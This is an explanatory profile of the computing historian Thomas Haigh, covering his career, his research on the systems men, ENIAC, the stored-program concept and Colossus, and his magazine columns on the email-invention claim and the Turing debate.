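# Thomas Haigh, historian of computing: career, books and history of artificial intelligence

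## Who is Thomas Haigh, and how did a computer scientist become a historian?

Thomas Haigh is a British-born historian of computing and a professor of history at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He first trained as a computer scientist. He is the lead author of *ENIAC in Action* (2016), about the programmable electronic computer that the US Army commissioned in 1943, and *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021), a survey from the 1940s to the smartphone. Since 2012 he has also written the "Historical Reflections" column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society of computer scientists. Many of his readers in computer science probably know him only from the column. One 2015 column had more than 115,000 downloads, according to *Haigh, Thomas, Prof. Ph.D*, a Siegen University profile that he wrote at least partly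 himself. Historians read him more for his research on how businesses used computers and what early machines could do, and for his long reviews of the historical literature on computing.

People who built computers and software have written a good deal of the history of computing. Their memoirs record what they saw and did, often decades later, and tend to lead up to the machine or idea that won. Academic historians, who usually were not there, work from documents of the time (minutes, manuals, letters, trade magazines) and check recollections against them. They also ask questions that participants had little reason to ask, such as who paid for a machine, who ran it all night, or why one name for it caught on. And they argue about historiography, the study of how history is written, including which questions, sources and storylines historians choose and why. Haigh noticed one gap early, writing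 in his *Chromium Plated Tabulator* (2001), a study of the first computers in American companies, that the field had "remarkably little to say about the people who ordered and used computers".

### From Manchester to Philadelphia

Haigh grew up in England and studied computer science at Manchester University from September 1991 to July 1995. His *Vita*, the CV on his personal website, lists a BSc with first-class honors and an MEng with distinction from a dual-degree program, along with a stipend and two internships from the British computer maker ICL. He was good at programming and design, but he writes in *About Me*, on the same site, that he found the questions in most computer science projects very narrow and was more drawn to "the relationship between the world of code and world of people".

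Haigh was already studying the institutions behind computer science as a student. The Royal Academy of Engineering gave him grants for thesis research in the United States in 1994 and in Britain over the following year. In 1995 he published a technical report at Manchester comparing how universities and companies in the two countries worked together on computer science research, an unusual subject to pursue for long in a computer science department.

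He went to the University of Pennsylvania in 1995 on a Fulbright award, which pays for foreign graduates to study in the United States. He turned down a Kennedy Scholarship to Harvard or MIT. He joined Penn's department of History and Sociology of Science, received an MA in August 1997 and completed his PhD in May 2003. His UWM faculty profile, *Thomas Haigh*, confirms all four degrees, while the dates and honors come from his own site.

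By his own account, Haigh "slowly became an historian" over six years in Philadelphia, specializing in twentieth-century America, technology, and the social history of work and business. He also studied the sociology of organizations with faculty at the Wharton School, Penn's business school. He earned money as a computer consultant for three or four months a year, mostly on database and internet projects, and taught a database course at Drexel University in 2001. Databases and corporate computer departments soon became his research subjects.

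He wrote his dissertation, "Technology, Information and Power: Managerial Technicians in the American Corporation, 1917–2000", under Walter Licht of Penn's history department. Managerial technicians were staff experts whose technical specialty was administration. They reorganized offices, designed forms, or ran punched-card machines and later computers, and many hoped this expertise would move them into management. Haigh's conference papers from those years cover several such groups, from the office reformers of 1917–1931 to the punched-card supervisors of the 1950s.

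### How he works: the systems men

Haigh's *Inventing Information Systems* (2001), published in *Business History Review* while he was still a doctoral candidate, is the best example of his early method. In the 1960s consultants, professors, journalists and computer makers widely agreed that large companies would soon run on a "totally integrated management information system", or MIS, a single computer system that would hold everything about the firm and give each manager whatever information he needed. Nobody managed to build one. Haigh wanted to know why so many people had believed in it, and how the word "information" came to be associated with computers.

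Haigh looked for the answer in one occupation, the self-described "systems men". They were paperwork experts at firms such as Shell and General Foods, with their own professional body, the Systems and Procedures Association. They wanted to redesign whole companies across departmental lines and report directly to the president. Haigh read their journal, the proceedings of their annual meetings, management conference reports, textbooks and the business press, and compared the speeches with surveys. In 1959 the association surveyed its members in 1,100 companies and found that around 80 percent of their groups handled procedure manuals, forms and the simplification of clerical work. Only a small proportion did the more ambitious work described in the speeches, and fewer than a third of the men supervised five or more people.

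When the computer arrived, IBM presented it as a machine for "electronic data processing", a natural extension of the punched-card equipment it already sold. Punched-card supervisors often took charge of it. The systems men risked becoming technicians if they followed the computer, or being forgotten by executives if they kept away from it.

Haigh argues that the systems men responded by redefining the computer's purpose. If it was meant to supply information to executives, and not just to process clerical data, then it belonged to experts in management. Before the 1950s, people mostly used "information" for the process of becoming informed, or for a quality of whatever informed them, and seldom for something a company could store. The consultant Charles Stein introduced the phrase "management information system" in 1959, at a small conference of the American Management Association. Within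 two years, talks on "total systems" filled the systems men's program. One of the speakers, Roger Christian, conceded that "most definitions seem to carry elements of a job description".

Other groups had reasons to join in. Computer makers could sell terminals, disk drives and larger machines, and nobody could measure the benefit of better decisions. Corporate accountants stood to lose, because their authority rested on supplying the figures that top management used. John Dearden, an expert on financial controls, attacked the whole idea in the mid-1960s. He denied that any general set of principles linked the information needs of, for example, marketing and finance, and he thought the "systems approach" was a fancy name for good management.

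Haigh found no record of a major company completing a fully integrated MIS in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1966 the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers. All reported working on objectives for a total system, but none planned to connect its programs to one another any time soon, and none planned to put a terminal in the boardroom. By the late 1970s the systems men held senior posts in large, secure computer departments, but they had not won managerial standing, and executives now saw them as technicians. The association between information and computers outlasted the project that had produced it. Haigh put the argument more bluntly in a 2002 conference talk, *The Fix is Information, Now What Was the Problem?*, arguing that "information problems were constructed to employ the computer".

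Speeches and trade articles are better evidence of what the systems men wanted than of daily life inside any one firm, and the surveys only partly make up for this. But Haigh is studying a concept and how it spread, and the speeches are the right source for that.

He went on to ask similar questions about the database management system, the software that stores and retrieves the records of almost every modern business. In *A Veritable Bucket of Facts* (2006), he traced the idea and the software separately. The idea of a "data base", a shared pool of facts, came from early military online systems and reached corporate managers in the early 1960s, though few companies achieved it. In *How Data Got its Base* (2009), Haigh traced the software back to 1950s programs for maintaining files and printing reports, some of which Share, an IBM users' group, had standardized. The idea and the software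 came together under one name only in the late 1960s, largely through a committee called the Data Base Task Group.

Haigh and the historian Thomas Bergin continued this history to 1983. Their paper, *The Commercialization of Database Management Systems, 1969–1983*, compares the capabilities and installed base of the leading commercial packages and documents how early users learned about them. In 2004, Haigh also spent two days interviewing Charles Bachman, who designed one of the first database systems. In the transcript, *Charles W. Bachman, Oral History with Thomas Haigh* (2006), Bachman discusses his part in the Task Group, whose standards drew heavily on his system.

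### Posts, prizes and an unpublished book

Haigh's *Vita* is the only source for most of the exact dates in his career. He taught and did research at Colby College in Maine from 2001 to 2003, and was a visiting assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University in the fall of 2003. He joined UWM's School of Information Studies as an assistant professor in 2004 and was promoted to associate professor in 2010.

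The school was not a good fit, as he tells it in *About Me*. He mostly taught project management and systems analysis to undergraduates. Historians build a career on books, but his new colleagues expected a couple of publications a year, and a book would not have counted instead. So he wrote articles and left his dissertation unpublished, though he reckons it would make "two fairly hefty books". He likes to blame its length on US immigration law, since he faced deportation once he graduated. He then put it off again for larger projects on ENIAC (from late 2011), the survey of modern computing (from 2017) and a history of artificial intelligence (from 2022). He says that the dissertation comes next and that he hopes to finish "before I die".

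Some of the articles won prizes. In 2017 the Business History Conference gave two to "IBM Rebuilds Europe: The Curious Case of the Transnational Typewriter", which he wrote with the Finnish historian Petri Paju. The Philip Scranton prize was for the best article of 2016 in the journal *Enterprise & Society*, and the Mira Wilkins prize was for the journal's best article that year on international and comparative history. In 2019 the Society for the History of Technology gave its Bernard S. Finn IEEE History Prize to "Colossus and Programmability", which he wrote with Mark Priestley about the British codebreaking machine. That prize goes to the best paper of a given year on the history of electrical technology, including computing. These details come from his own list, although *Thomas Haigh*, a profile by the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe, also mentions prizes from both societies.

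He moved to UWM's History Department in 2017 and became a full professor there in 2019. He received a courtesy appointment in computer science in 2020. He chaired the History Department from 2024 to 2026, though several profiles don't yet reflect the end of his term. UWM's (2025) list of department chairs includes him for 2025–26. On October 16, 2026, UWM's *News* page carried a "Letter from the Former Chair", whose writer looks back on two years in the job, which fits Haigh's dates.

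From 2016 to 2023 he was also Comenius Visiting Professor of Computing History at Siegen University in Germany. The appointment was part-time and attached to a research center on "Media of Cooperation". He visited mainly in January and June, when Siegen was in session and Milwaukee had no classes. Siegen's profile of him still lists the post as current and his Milwaukee rank as associate professor.

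The main activity of his first years there was a series of "Early Digital" workshops. American historians of computing had tended to write about computers and the companies that made them, while German media scholars had a tradition of studying the physical side of media technology. Haigh wanted to combine these approaches and widen what counted as the history of computing. The first workshop, in June 2016, covered early digital platforms other than ENIAC, and another in January 2017 grew into *Exploring the Early Digital* (2019), a collection he edited. A second book, *Defining Digitalities*, is forthcoming. Three working papers toward it came out in 2023, including "What's Digital About Digits?" He wrote two of the three with his Siegen colleague Sebastian Giessmann.

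### Interviews, committees and old machines

Haigh chaired SIGCIS, the computing history group of the Society for the History of Technology, from 2005 to 2014, according to his CV (his Siegen profile gives the end date as 2015). In those years, he writes, the group started annual workshops, an endowed book prize and travel awards for graduate students.

He has also recorded 38 career-length oral histories, most of them for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, which hired him as a consultant in 2003 to document the history of scientific software. The median interview lasted about five hours. The longest, with the Turing Award winner William Kahan, took more than twenty hours, and its transcript runs to 158,000 words. Archives have put the transcripts online for other historians. The Computer History Museum, for instance, has his interview with the database writer C. J. Date.

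Since 2015 he has edited the ACM's website on the winners of its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He oversees video interviews with the winners and writes or commissions their biographies. The ones he wrote include those of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and of the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2024 he became volunteer chair of the history committee of the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body.

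The Retrolab at Milwaukee grew out of an honors seminar on how the computer became universal, which Haigh started in the spring of 2022. A generation earlier he could have assumed that undergraduates knew an IBM PC from an Apple Macintosh, but his students found such distinctions hard to grasp without handling the machines. He collected and refurbished computers from the 1980s and 1990s for them to use, and he says the repair work has also taught him a good deal about the period. According to UWM, the lab now has about 50 vintage computers, the oldest from the 1970s, and is one of only four of its kind in the country.

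## What do his main books argue about the computer?

*ENIAC in Action* covers about twelve years of one machine's history, while *A New History of Modern Computing* covers nearly eighty years of computing in general. In both books, Haigh treats the computer as something its users kept rebuilding long after its inventors had stopped working on it.

Haigh wrote the ENIAC book with Mark Priestley, a former programmer who became a historian, and Crispin Rope, who had been interested in the machine since reading a 1947 pamphlet about it. Rope family charities funded the research. The slides for Haigh and Priestley's talk *Working on ENIAC* (2016) list two of these charities as sponsors, and Haigh's *Vita* lists him as a consultant to the family's trusts on ENIAC and Colossus, a British codebreaking machine. Much of the book's argument first appeared in three 2014 journal articles, which the three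 men reworked for the book, according to *The Articles*, a page on the ENIAC in Action website.

### How users rebuilt ENIAC

At first, people programmed ENIAC by running cables between its units and setting switches on each one, rather than by giving it a list of instructions. Twenty of the units were accumulators, which each stored a number and could add to it. Others did jobs such as multiplication. When a pulse arrived along a cable, the unit did whatever its switches specified. Haigh, Priestley and Rope write in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* that the pulse carried only one message, "Go!" A unit called the master programmer counted the repetitions in loops.

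This made ENIAC fast but awkward. The multiplier had 24 controls, each good for one multiplication in the program, and the master programmer had only ten "steppers" to handle loops and branches. A complicated problem could need more of these parts than ENIAC had. W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on the machine, compared each setup to designing a new special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's components.

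Around April 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realized that people could wire those components once, as a general-purpose computer, and then leave the wiring alone. ENIAC had three "function tables", banks of knobs with each knob holding one decimal digit. Its designers had meant them for tables of numbers, but under the new plan programmers would use them to dial in instructions, each identified by a two-digit code. The fixed wiring would read a code, trigger the matching operations and move on to the next. Adele Goldstine, who had written the machine's technical manual, drew up a detailed plan that July with 51 types of instruction. She gave eight accumulators to arithmetic and three to control, which left nine for storing data.

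A running program could not turn the knobs, so it could not alter its own instructions. But programs often need to apply the same instruction to different data, such as the next table entry on each pass through a loop. Goldstine and her colleagues solved this by keeping the address in an accumulator, where the program could change it. For conditional jumps, the program similarly stored a destination in advance, and ENIAC jumped there only if the number in accumulator 15 was positive.

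Nicholas Metropolis, a veteran of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, began converting ENIAC on March 29, 1948. He had 79 instructions in place by April 6, and the first adequate demonstration took place on April 12, according to the operators' log. Faults kept interrupting the work until he slowed the machine's clock from 100 to 60 kilohertz on April 28. An addition now took 1,200 microseconds, up from 200 in the original ENIAC, but users could run much longer programs, read them off the knobs and correct them by hand.

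Richard Clippinger, a mathematician at the army laboratory that ran ENIAC, later claimed the original idea for the conversion. Haigh and his coauthors checked this against a report Clippinger wrote in 1948, in which he credited von Neumann with the suggestion. They also read his testimony in the ENIAC patent trial, where he claimed to have invented an earlier, more limited technique. He dated it to after April or May 1946, but could not explain why an engineer had already drawn the necessary adapter in January. The documents from the time are clearly better evidence than his later claim.

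### Simulating a bomb with punched cards

Von Neumann wanted the conversion partly because Los Alamos had calculations waiting. Physicists could estimate what one neutron would probably do inside an exploding bomb, but no manageable equation described the behavior of all the neutrons together. Monte Carlo simulation instead follows a sample of imaginary neutrons, using random numbers to determine what happens to each one, and the results give a statistical estimate of how all the neutrons behave.

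In *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope reconstruct the program from flow diagrams, a complete listing of its second version and the operators' log. Each punched card held the state of one neutron. ENIAC read the card and calculated how far the neutron would travel before it hit something or crossed into a different material. In a collision, the neutron might bounce off, be absorbed by a nucleus, or split the nucleus and release up to four new neutrons. ENIAC then punched a card with the result.

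The first plan, from March 1947, was a single sequence of 81 steps, and von Neumann expected it to take up 80 to 90 percent of ENIAC's capacity under the old method of control. The new method let ENIAC follow a neutron through several events before punching a new card. It also let ENIAC make its own random numbers, by squaring a long number and keeping the middle digits, so nobody had to prepare them on cards. The December 1947 flow diagram had 79 operation boxes. One of them was a subroutine, a block of code that the program entered from two places, returning each time to the right point in the main sequence. Historians usually credit this kind of subroutine to David Wheeler's work on EDSAC, a Cambridge computer that began running in 1949. Haigh and his coauthors believe ENIAC ran one first.

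The simulations matter because they show that the converted ENIAC could run a large scientific program. The program's second version had about 840 instructions, with loops, conditional jumps and calculated addresses. Later programmers would recognize this style, so the program belongs in the history of software much more clearly than a short demonstration would.

### What is wrong with "stored program"?

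Most histories trace the start of modern computing to the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated under von Neumann's name in 1945 and described a successor to ENIAC. On the usual account, its great idea was the stored program. The historian Doron Swade once asked computer pioneers and other historians why the stored program was so important. They all agreed that it was but gave different reasons.

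In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope think Swade was right to be confused. Taken literally, "stored program" rules out almost nothing, since every computer has to hold its program in some form, even if only on paper tape. The word "program" never appears in the First Draft. Von Neumann wrote of "code" and "memory", and he was tentative about keeping code and data together, calling it "tempting" to treat the whole memory as one organ.

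The earliest use of "stored program" they found is from 1949, in a small IBM team in Poughkeepsie, New York. The team had built an experimental computer around an existing calculator that already had a plugboard for short programs, and needed a name for the programs held in electronic memory instead. The phrase spread modestly in the 1950s, but few people used it in the 1960s, when every digital computer worked this way. It returned in the 1970s as a historian's term, helped by a 1972 book by Herman Goldstine, Adele's husband and von Neumann's collaborator. Later writers attached it to Alan Turing's theoretical work on universal machines, though the people building computers in the 1940s seldom mentioned that work.

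Builders at the time liked the EDVAC design for more practical reasons. ENIAC had nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, which were bulky and unreliable, and about 11,000 of them went into a memory that held just 200 digits. EDSAC, which followed the EDVAC design, needed around 3,000 tubes in all.

The First Draft restricts a program's ability to rewrite itself. One bit in each word of memory marked it as code or data, and a program could change only the address part of an instruction. Later designers dropped the restriction. Many accounts also treat self-modification as the essence of the stored program, which is hard to reconcile with treating the First Draft as the founding statement of the idea.

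Haigh and his coauthors would replace the phrase with three groups of ideas from the 1945 design. The "EDVAC hardware paradigm" is an all-electronic binary machine with a large fast memory and as few parts as possible. The "von Neumann architecture paradigm" covers the division into memory, control and arithmetic units, with one operation at a time. They call the third group the modern code paradigm, and it has six features:

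1. The computer runs the whole program without human help, apart from work on input and output devices.
2. The program is a single sequence of instructions, in numbered memory locations along with data.
3. Each instruction specifies one operation from a fixed set.
4. The computer usually follows the instructions in a set order.
5. An instruction can make it jump to another point in the program.
6. The address that an instruction works on can change during the run.

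Builders in the 1940s could adopt some groups without the others. Andrew Booth's ARC, for example, had the new code and architecture but used electromechanical relays instead of tubes. The converted ENIAC had the new code, only imitated the architecture, and kept its thousands of tubes. The 1945 hardware was obsolete within about a decade, but processors still run machine code of broadly the same kind.

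The list relies partly on hindsight. The authors chose features of the First Draft that had become standard by the 1950s, and they chose them while studying ENIAC, which fits the list. ENIAC fits the second feature only partly, though, because it kept instructions and constants together but had to put changing data in its accumulators. Still, the authors tie each feature to a passage in the First Draft and acknowledge what ENIAC lacked. A reader can accept the three groups without accepting the importance the authors give to ENIAC.

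### The contest over "firsts"

Early writers on computing history, many of them computer scientists, argued at length about which computer came first. By the 1980s they had reached a truce by giving each machine its own string of adjectives. Two British machines shared the title of first stored-program computer. The Manchester "Baby", a small test machine, was the first to run a stored program, and EDSAC was the first practical stored-program computer. Haigh and his coauthors suggest that the vagueness of "stored program" helped prevent further argument, since people could agree on which machines qualified without agreeing why.

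The truce also depended on a wrong date. Herman Goldstine wrote in his 1972 book that the converted ENIAC first ran on September 16, 1948, nearly three months after the Baby, and later historians generally believed him. The log shows that it was running in April. Haigh and colleagues compare the machines in detail:

| | Converted ENIAC | Manchester Baby | EDSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ran in this form | April 12, 1948 | June 21, 1948 | May 6, 1949 |
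| Memory for programs | About 3,600 decimal digits, read-only | 32 words | 512 words |
| Memory a program could change | 200 decimal digits | The same 32 words | The same 512 words |
| Longest program, before space for data | About 1,460 instructions | 32 instructions | 512 instructions |

Haigh and his co-authors doubt that EDSAC could have run the Monte Carlo calculations usefully, even with a shortened program, because its paper tape was slow and couldn't be sorted like punched cards. But they don't call ENIAC the first stored-program computer, because they think the term is too muddled to settle the matter. They also concede that the converted ENIAC was not a significant model for later builders, who were much more excited by the Manchester Baby's new kind of memory.

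The same articles still credit ENIAC with the first program in the modern code paradigm, the first computerized Monte Carlo simulation and probably the first subroutine of Wheeler's kind. But these are narrow claims about particular programs, and other historians can check them against the documents.

### Who did the work?

ENIAC's first operators were all women. People now celebrate them as the first computer programmers, but they took the job as operators and worked hands-on with the machine around the clock, according to an announcement of a talk by Haigh and Priestley from MITH (2016), a digital humanities center at the University of Maryland. Haigh and Priestley argue that historians have left operations work out of the story, although no computer is useful without it.

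The Monte Carlo runs are a good example of that work. After each pass, operators sorted ENIAC's output cards into three trays: one for neutrons that had escaped or been absorbed, one for neutrons that had reached the end of the current time period, and one for nuclei that had split. The cards in the third tray went back into the machine until no new ones appeared. Operators then copied or discarded cards by hand so that the next period began with exactly 100. The "automatic" computer was one part of a process that also needed sorting machines and people.

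Women also did much of the planning and coding. Jean Bartik, one of the original operators, led a five-person group in Philadelphia that worked on the conversion. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, took over the diagrams and code for Monte Carlo, although her formal education in mathematics had ended at school. She compared programming to an "amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle". The chapter abstract for *ENIAC Tries Its Luck* credits her with the leading role in turning the flow diagrams into code, and describes her and Metropolis working around the clock to make the program and the machine usable. Haigh and his coauthors are just as strict with claims that favor women. According to the jacket of Bartik's memoir, she led the team that turned ENIAC into the first stored-program computer in 1946. They reject this claim because it matches neither what happened nor what the memoir itself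 says.

### What reviewers thought of the ENIAC book

In *ENIAC* (2016), his review for SIAM News, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the book "a major contribution to the history of early computing". He admired its careful use of evidence and its effort to understand what people thought at the time. He also found "no startling revelations or revolutionary conceptual frameworks" in it, and noted that neither character portraits nor a clear explanation of ENIAC's architecture was among its priorities. The low priority given to explaining the architecture may matter most to a newcomer, though Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum recommended the book to anyone who had ever wondered how ENIAC worked.

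Spicer's comment is on the book's website, ENIAC in Action, where the authors have collected favorable extracts. The historian David Theodore agrees with Davis that the book is not revolutionary, but considers this a strength. He praises the authors for careful additions to existing scholarship in a field that "fetishizes innovation". Joseph Grcar expected the book to become the standard reference on ENIAC. The site also quotes the back-cover endorsement by Paul Ceruzzi, who began writing a book with Haigh the following year. These extracts show that specialists took the work seriously, but the authors had no reason to include objections.

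### Was Colossus programmable?

Engineers at the British Post Office, led by Tommy Flowers, built the first Colossus in 1943 to help read German teleprinter messages. Colossus stayed secret until the 1970s, when the computer scientist Brian Randell brought it to public attention. In *The COLOSSUS*, he described a series of "programmable electronic digital computers", the first of them operational in 1943. That would put Colossus ahead of ENIAC, and in 2015 it was labelled the world's first electronic digital computer on a British postage stamp.

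Haigh and Priestley had accepted in the ENIAC book that Colossus was a computer. They changed their minds after studying wartime records and the work of the team that rebuilt a Colossus at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center. Their argument in *Colossus and Programmability* (2018) depends on distinguishing whether a machine follows a program from whether its users can write a new one.

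Colossus did follow a program by their definition, because it carried out a series of distinct operations over time. It read a loop of message tape at up to 5,000 characters a second and compared the message with simulated code wheels, counting how often a chosen pattern appeared. At the end of the tape it printed any promising count, moved a wheel to its next position and started again. Finding the settings of the first two wheels took 1,271 of these trials.

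Operators could change a great deal on Colossus by plugging cables and setting switches. They chose the inputs and combined them through logic circuits, which determined whether to add one to each of up to five counters. But the totals went only to the printer, so they could not affect what the machine did next, and operators could not reorder its steps. Haigh and Priestley compare this to a washing machine, whose owner picks a cycle and adjusts it but doesn't program it. They also deny that Colossus was a computer, since the only arithmetic it did was counting and nobody called it a computer at the time. Flowers preferred to call it a "processor".

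The case for calling Colossus programmable rests on how many jobs it could do. Benjamin Wells, a contributor to a 2006 book on Colossus, wrote that it supported many different algorithms through "flexible programming". In *What does "programmable" mean?*, a 2015 mailing-list exchange with Haigh, a correspondent who signed himself Brian, and was probably Randell, pointed out that codebreakers had also used Colossus for the very different task of working out the patterns on the wheels. He thought it could apparently even multiply, though not practically, and suggested distinguishing "practical" from "theoretical" programmability. He admitted that he had no answer to Haigh's question about the minimum flexibility a programmable machine needs. S. Barry Cooper went further and suggested that Colossus might be able to handle any problem a computer can, given enough time and storage.

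Haigh and Priestley answer that an algorithm is a series of steps, and that Colossus had only one. Different switch settings changed the test inside a step. They also reply that a machine that could almost multiply was still very different from one built for calculation.

Flowers's own article, *Design of Colossus* (1983), contains evidence for both sides. He described a fixed "master control program", which supports Haigh and Priestley, but he also called the operators' settings "programs" and wrote of a "cryptanalyst-programmer". An introductory passage printed with the article, apparently by someone else, calls the machine "programmable by means of a switchboard".

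The disagreement here is more about words than about the machinery. Haigh and Priestley admit that it is hard to distinguish a new program from a new setting. Their definition is broad in one respect, since it would count a player piano as programmable by anyone able to punch new rolls. It is also clear enough to apply to other machines, unlike the older descriptions of Colossus. Cooper's claim looks much weaker than Wells's, because the logic circuits kept no record of earlier steps to work from. The Society for the History of Technology (2019) praised the analysis as well researched when it gave the article its Finn Prize.

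They don't think this makes Colossus less important. It was doing a full load of work by March 1944, less than two months after delivery, while other electronic machines of the period typically took about a year to become reliable. They would rather place it in the history of digital communications, Flowers's own field.

### How the computer became universal

Ceruzzi, a historian and curator at the Smithsonian, had published *A History of Modern Computing* in 1998. In *About Me*, Haigh calls it the most cited overview of the subject. He and Ceruzzi set out to replace it with a book that made room for smartphones, the internet, video games and modern personal computers, and *A New History of Modern Computing* was essentially a new book. The 2014 article on the stored program had earlier quoted a definition from one of Ceruzzi's other books as an example of the conventional view.

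Haigh told the UWM magazine In Focus (2022) that he and Ceruzzi made each chapter of their survey the story of one transformation rather than a list of inventions. In each, he said, a particular community of users and producers remade the computer into something new. The chapter titles follow this pattern, as in "The Computer Becomes Office Equipment". A strict year-by-year account would have had to keep jumping between scientific, business and military computing, which developed in parallel or overlapped.

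The office chapter, for example, covers the change that came about because office workers and the companies selling to them wanted different things from a computer than physicists did. Its title names a use and a place, whereas a history of inventions would name a machine or a date. This is close to Haigh's approach in his early work on companies and their systems men, but applied to one stage in a much longer history.

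The book opens in 1946 with ENIAC, which filled a large room, was hard to reprogram and did numerical calculations. Billions of people now use computers to shop, play games and watch films. Haigh thinks this path may be unique in the history of technology. Most technologies change quickly at first and then settle down, but the computer's cost, appearance, users and uses kept changing for decades.

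That is what Haigh means by "becoming universal", a phrase he used as the title of a 2022 column about the book. In computer science, a universal machine is one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given unlimited time and memory. This meaning goes back to Turing. A machine could be universal in his sense and still be of no use in an office. Haigh is interested in how the computer became universal over time, as more and more groups found it useful and changed it to suit themselves. He returned to the book's place among other histories of computing in a 2024 chapter, "Writing the Big Story".

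## What has he used his magazine column to argue?

Haigh reaches far more readers through "Historical Reflections" than he could through a history journal. *Communications* goes to the members of the ACM, few of whom trained as historians. He estimated in 2015 that they numbered about 1% of America's 10 million or more information technology workers. He writes one to three columns a year, usually three to eight pages long. His *Vita*, which already includes work from 2026, lists 23 columns from January 2012 to February 2025 and none after that. The last five are about AI.

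The other 18 columns cover subjects as varied as the IBM PC, packaged software and the early history of programming. Three from 2021 look back at well-known accounts of computer work. Haigh described the second of these in a mailing-list post, *CACM essay about Levy's 1984 book Hackers* (2021). Steven Levy's book is the source of the much-quoted "hacker ethic", and Haigh thought it richer and stranger than readers of the ethic's bullet-point version would expect.

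In 2012 Haigh wrote that historians had to find a way to make their "patient accumulation of facts" convincing to a broader audience. In his best-known columns, he does this by examining the evidence for something that journalists or computer scientists believe about the past.

### Did a schoolboy invent email?

V.A. Shiva Ayyadurai wrote a program called EMAIL as a teenager in New Jersey and later claimed to have invented email. He built several websites around the claim, and a public relations firm promoted it. According to his infographic, he "designed and deployed" the system in 1980 for the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey. The *Washington Post* dated the invention to 1978, while a press release from Ayyadurai gave email's birthday as August 30, 1982.

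All three dates are too late. In *Seven Lessons From Bad History* (2012), Haigh points out that people at MIT had been using email for 15 years by 1980, and that messages had crossed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, since 1971. CompuServe was selling email to the public, and Xerox had built an office system with a mouse and a graphical display. Volunteers helping Haigh with his research found user manuals for the Xerox software, as well as a video in which members of Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign team discussed the commercial email service they had used.

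Some reporters made a narrower claim on Ayyadurai's behalf. *Time*'s website credited him with email in its current form, and the *Post* credited him with the first "to", "from", "cc" and "bcc" fields. Listing older systems doesn't fully answer this claim, since they might have lacked those features. Haigh replies that nothing on Ayyadurai's websites showed that his program had any important unique feature or influenced later programs. He left the detailed rebuttal to a longer web article from March 2012. He allows that Ayyadurai was perhaps the first to name a program file "email", although others had already used the word in print in 1979.

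Ayyadurai also relied on a 1982 certificate of copyright in his source code. Copyright protects a program's text. Unlike a patent, it doesn't show that the program was new, and it gives no rights over a short name, as a trademark might. The *Post*'s reporter, Emi Kolawole, missed these differences and presented the copyright as a generous alternative to a patent. The historian Andrew Russell wrote in a mailing-list thread, *Any suggestions for first uses of "e-mail" or "email"?*, that one community can develop a technology and somebody else can coin its popular name.

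Most of the column is about how the story got into print. Blogs short of money and material picked up the press release, and *Time*'s website ran a long interview. In February 2012 the *Post* printed an extract from Kolawole's online article, apparently without further checking. Haigh's future coauthor Paul Ceruzzi "choked on [his] Cheerios" when he opened the paper. The *Post*'s ombudsman, who handled readers' complaints, first defended the story by asking whether his critics could have done so much work in one day. He later admitted his defense was sloppy and contained errors of its own.

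The *Post* then planned an exchange in which Ayyadurai would answer his critics, Haigh would supply the historical context, and the internet pioneer Dave Crocker would describe email work in the 1970s. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote a fourth article. After a series of odd edits, including one that replaced Ayyadurai's name throughout Haigh's article with phrases like "a teenager", the *Post* dropped the articles by Haigh, Chomsky and Ayyadurai.

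Haigh was involved in this quarrel and could only guess at what was happening inside the newspaper, but the dates of the earlier systems don't depend on his account of it. His conclusion about the media is less well supported. He says bloggers, readers and Wikipedia volunteers separated truth from fiction better than large media companies did. They did correct the story faster, and Wikipedia's editors reversed Ayyadurai's changes to the "Email" entry within hours, but blogs had also spread the story to begin with.

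Haigh admits that historians had little influence. He thinks the *Post* apologized only because people who had built and used early email kept complaining. Lee (2012) responded to the column in a blog post, *Just the Facts, M'am*. Lee was struck by the column's grimness and by how hard it had been just to get the facts right, but was encouraged that Haigh was "fighting the good fight".

### Did Turing invent the computer?

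Alan Turing was a far more serious candidate for the title of founder. In a 1936 paper on mathematical logic, he asked whether a mechanical procedure could settle which statements are provable. To answer this, he imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a table of rules. A "universal" machine of this kind can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine's rules. After the war, Turing designed a real computer, the ACE, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

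The centenary of Alan Turing's birth in 2012 produced conferences, an opera and dozens of books. In *Who Begat Computing?* (2013), Moshe Vardi, the editor of *Communications*, warned that celebration might be turning into hagiography and rejected the claim that Turing had invented the stored program. The philosopher Jack Copeland replied in HuffPost with *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013). He agreed that John von Neumann had written the first paper on how to build such a machine electronically, but maintained that "the fundamental conception" was Turing's.

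*Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014) summarizes Copeland's case, which Haigh considered the best available for that side of the argument. Copeland had set it out more fully with Diane Proudfoot. They held that von Neumann had repeatedly credited Turing with the basic idea behind his own 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", and that Turing had wanted to build a real machine from the start.

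Haigh's first objection is about sources. He points out that documents from the 1940s barely mention Turing's theory. The evidence that Turing wanted to build a computer in 1936 comes from one of his former lecturers, who recalled it long after real computers existed, rather than from a letter or diary of the time. Haigh compares Copeland's work to a good legal brief, detailed but always pushing the reader in one direction.

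He also invites readers to compare the two texts. Numbered memory locations, and instructions made up of an operation code followed by an address, are central to the First Draft but absent from the 1936 paper. Turing never described a machine changing its own instructions, and the First Draft restricted the practice, although writers often say that von Neumann took the idea of a program that rewrites itself from Turing. Charles Babbage had thought of one machine doing many jobs in the nineteenth century, and von Neumann knew about several machines controlled by paper tape that were already running before 1945.

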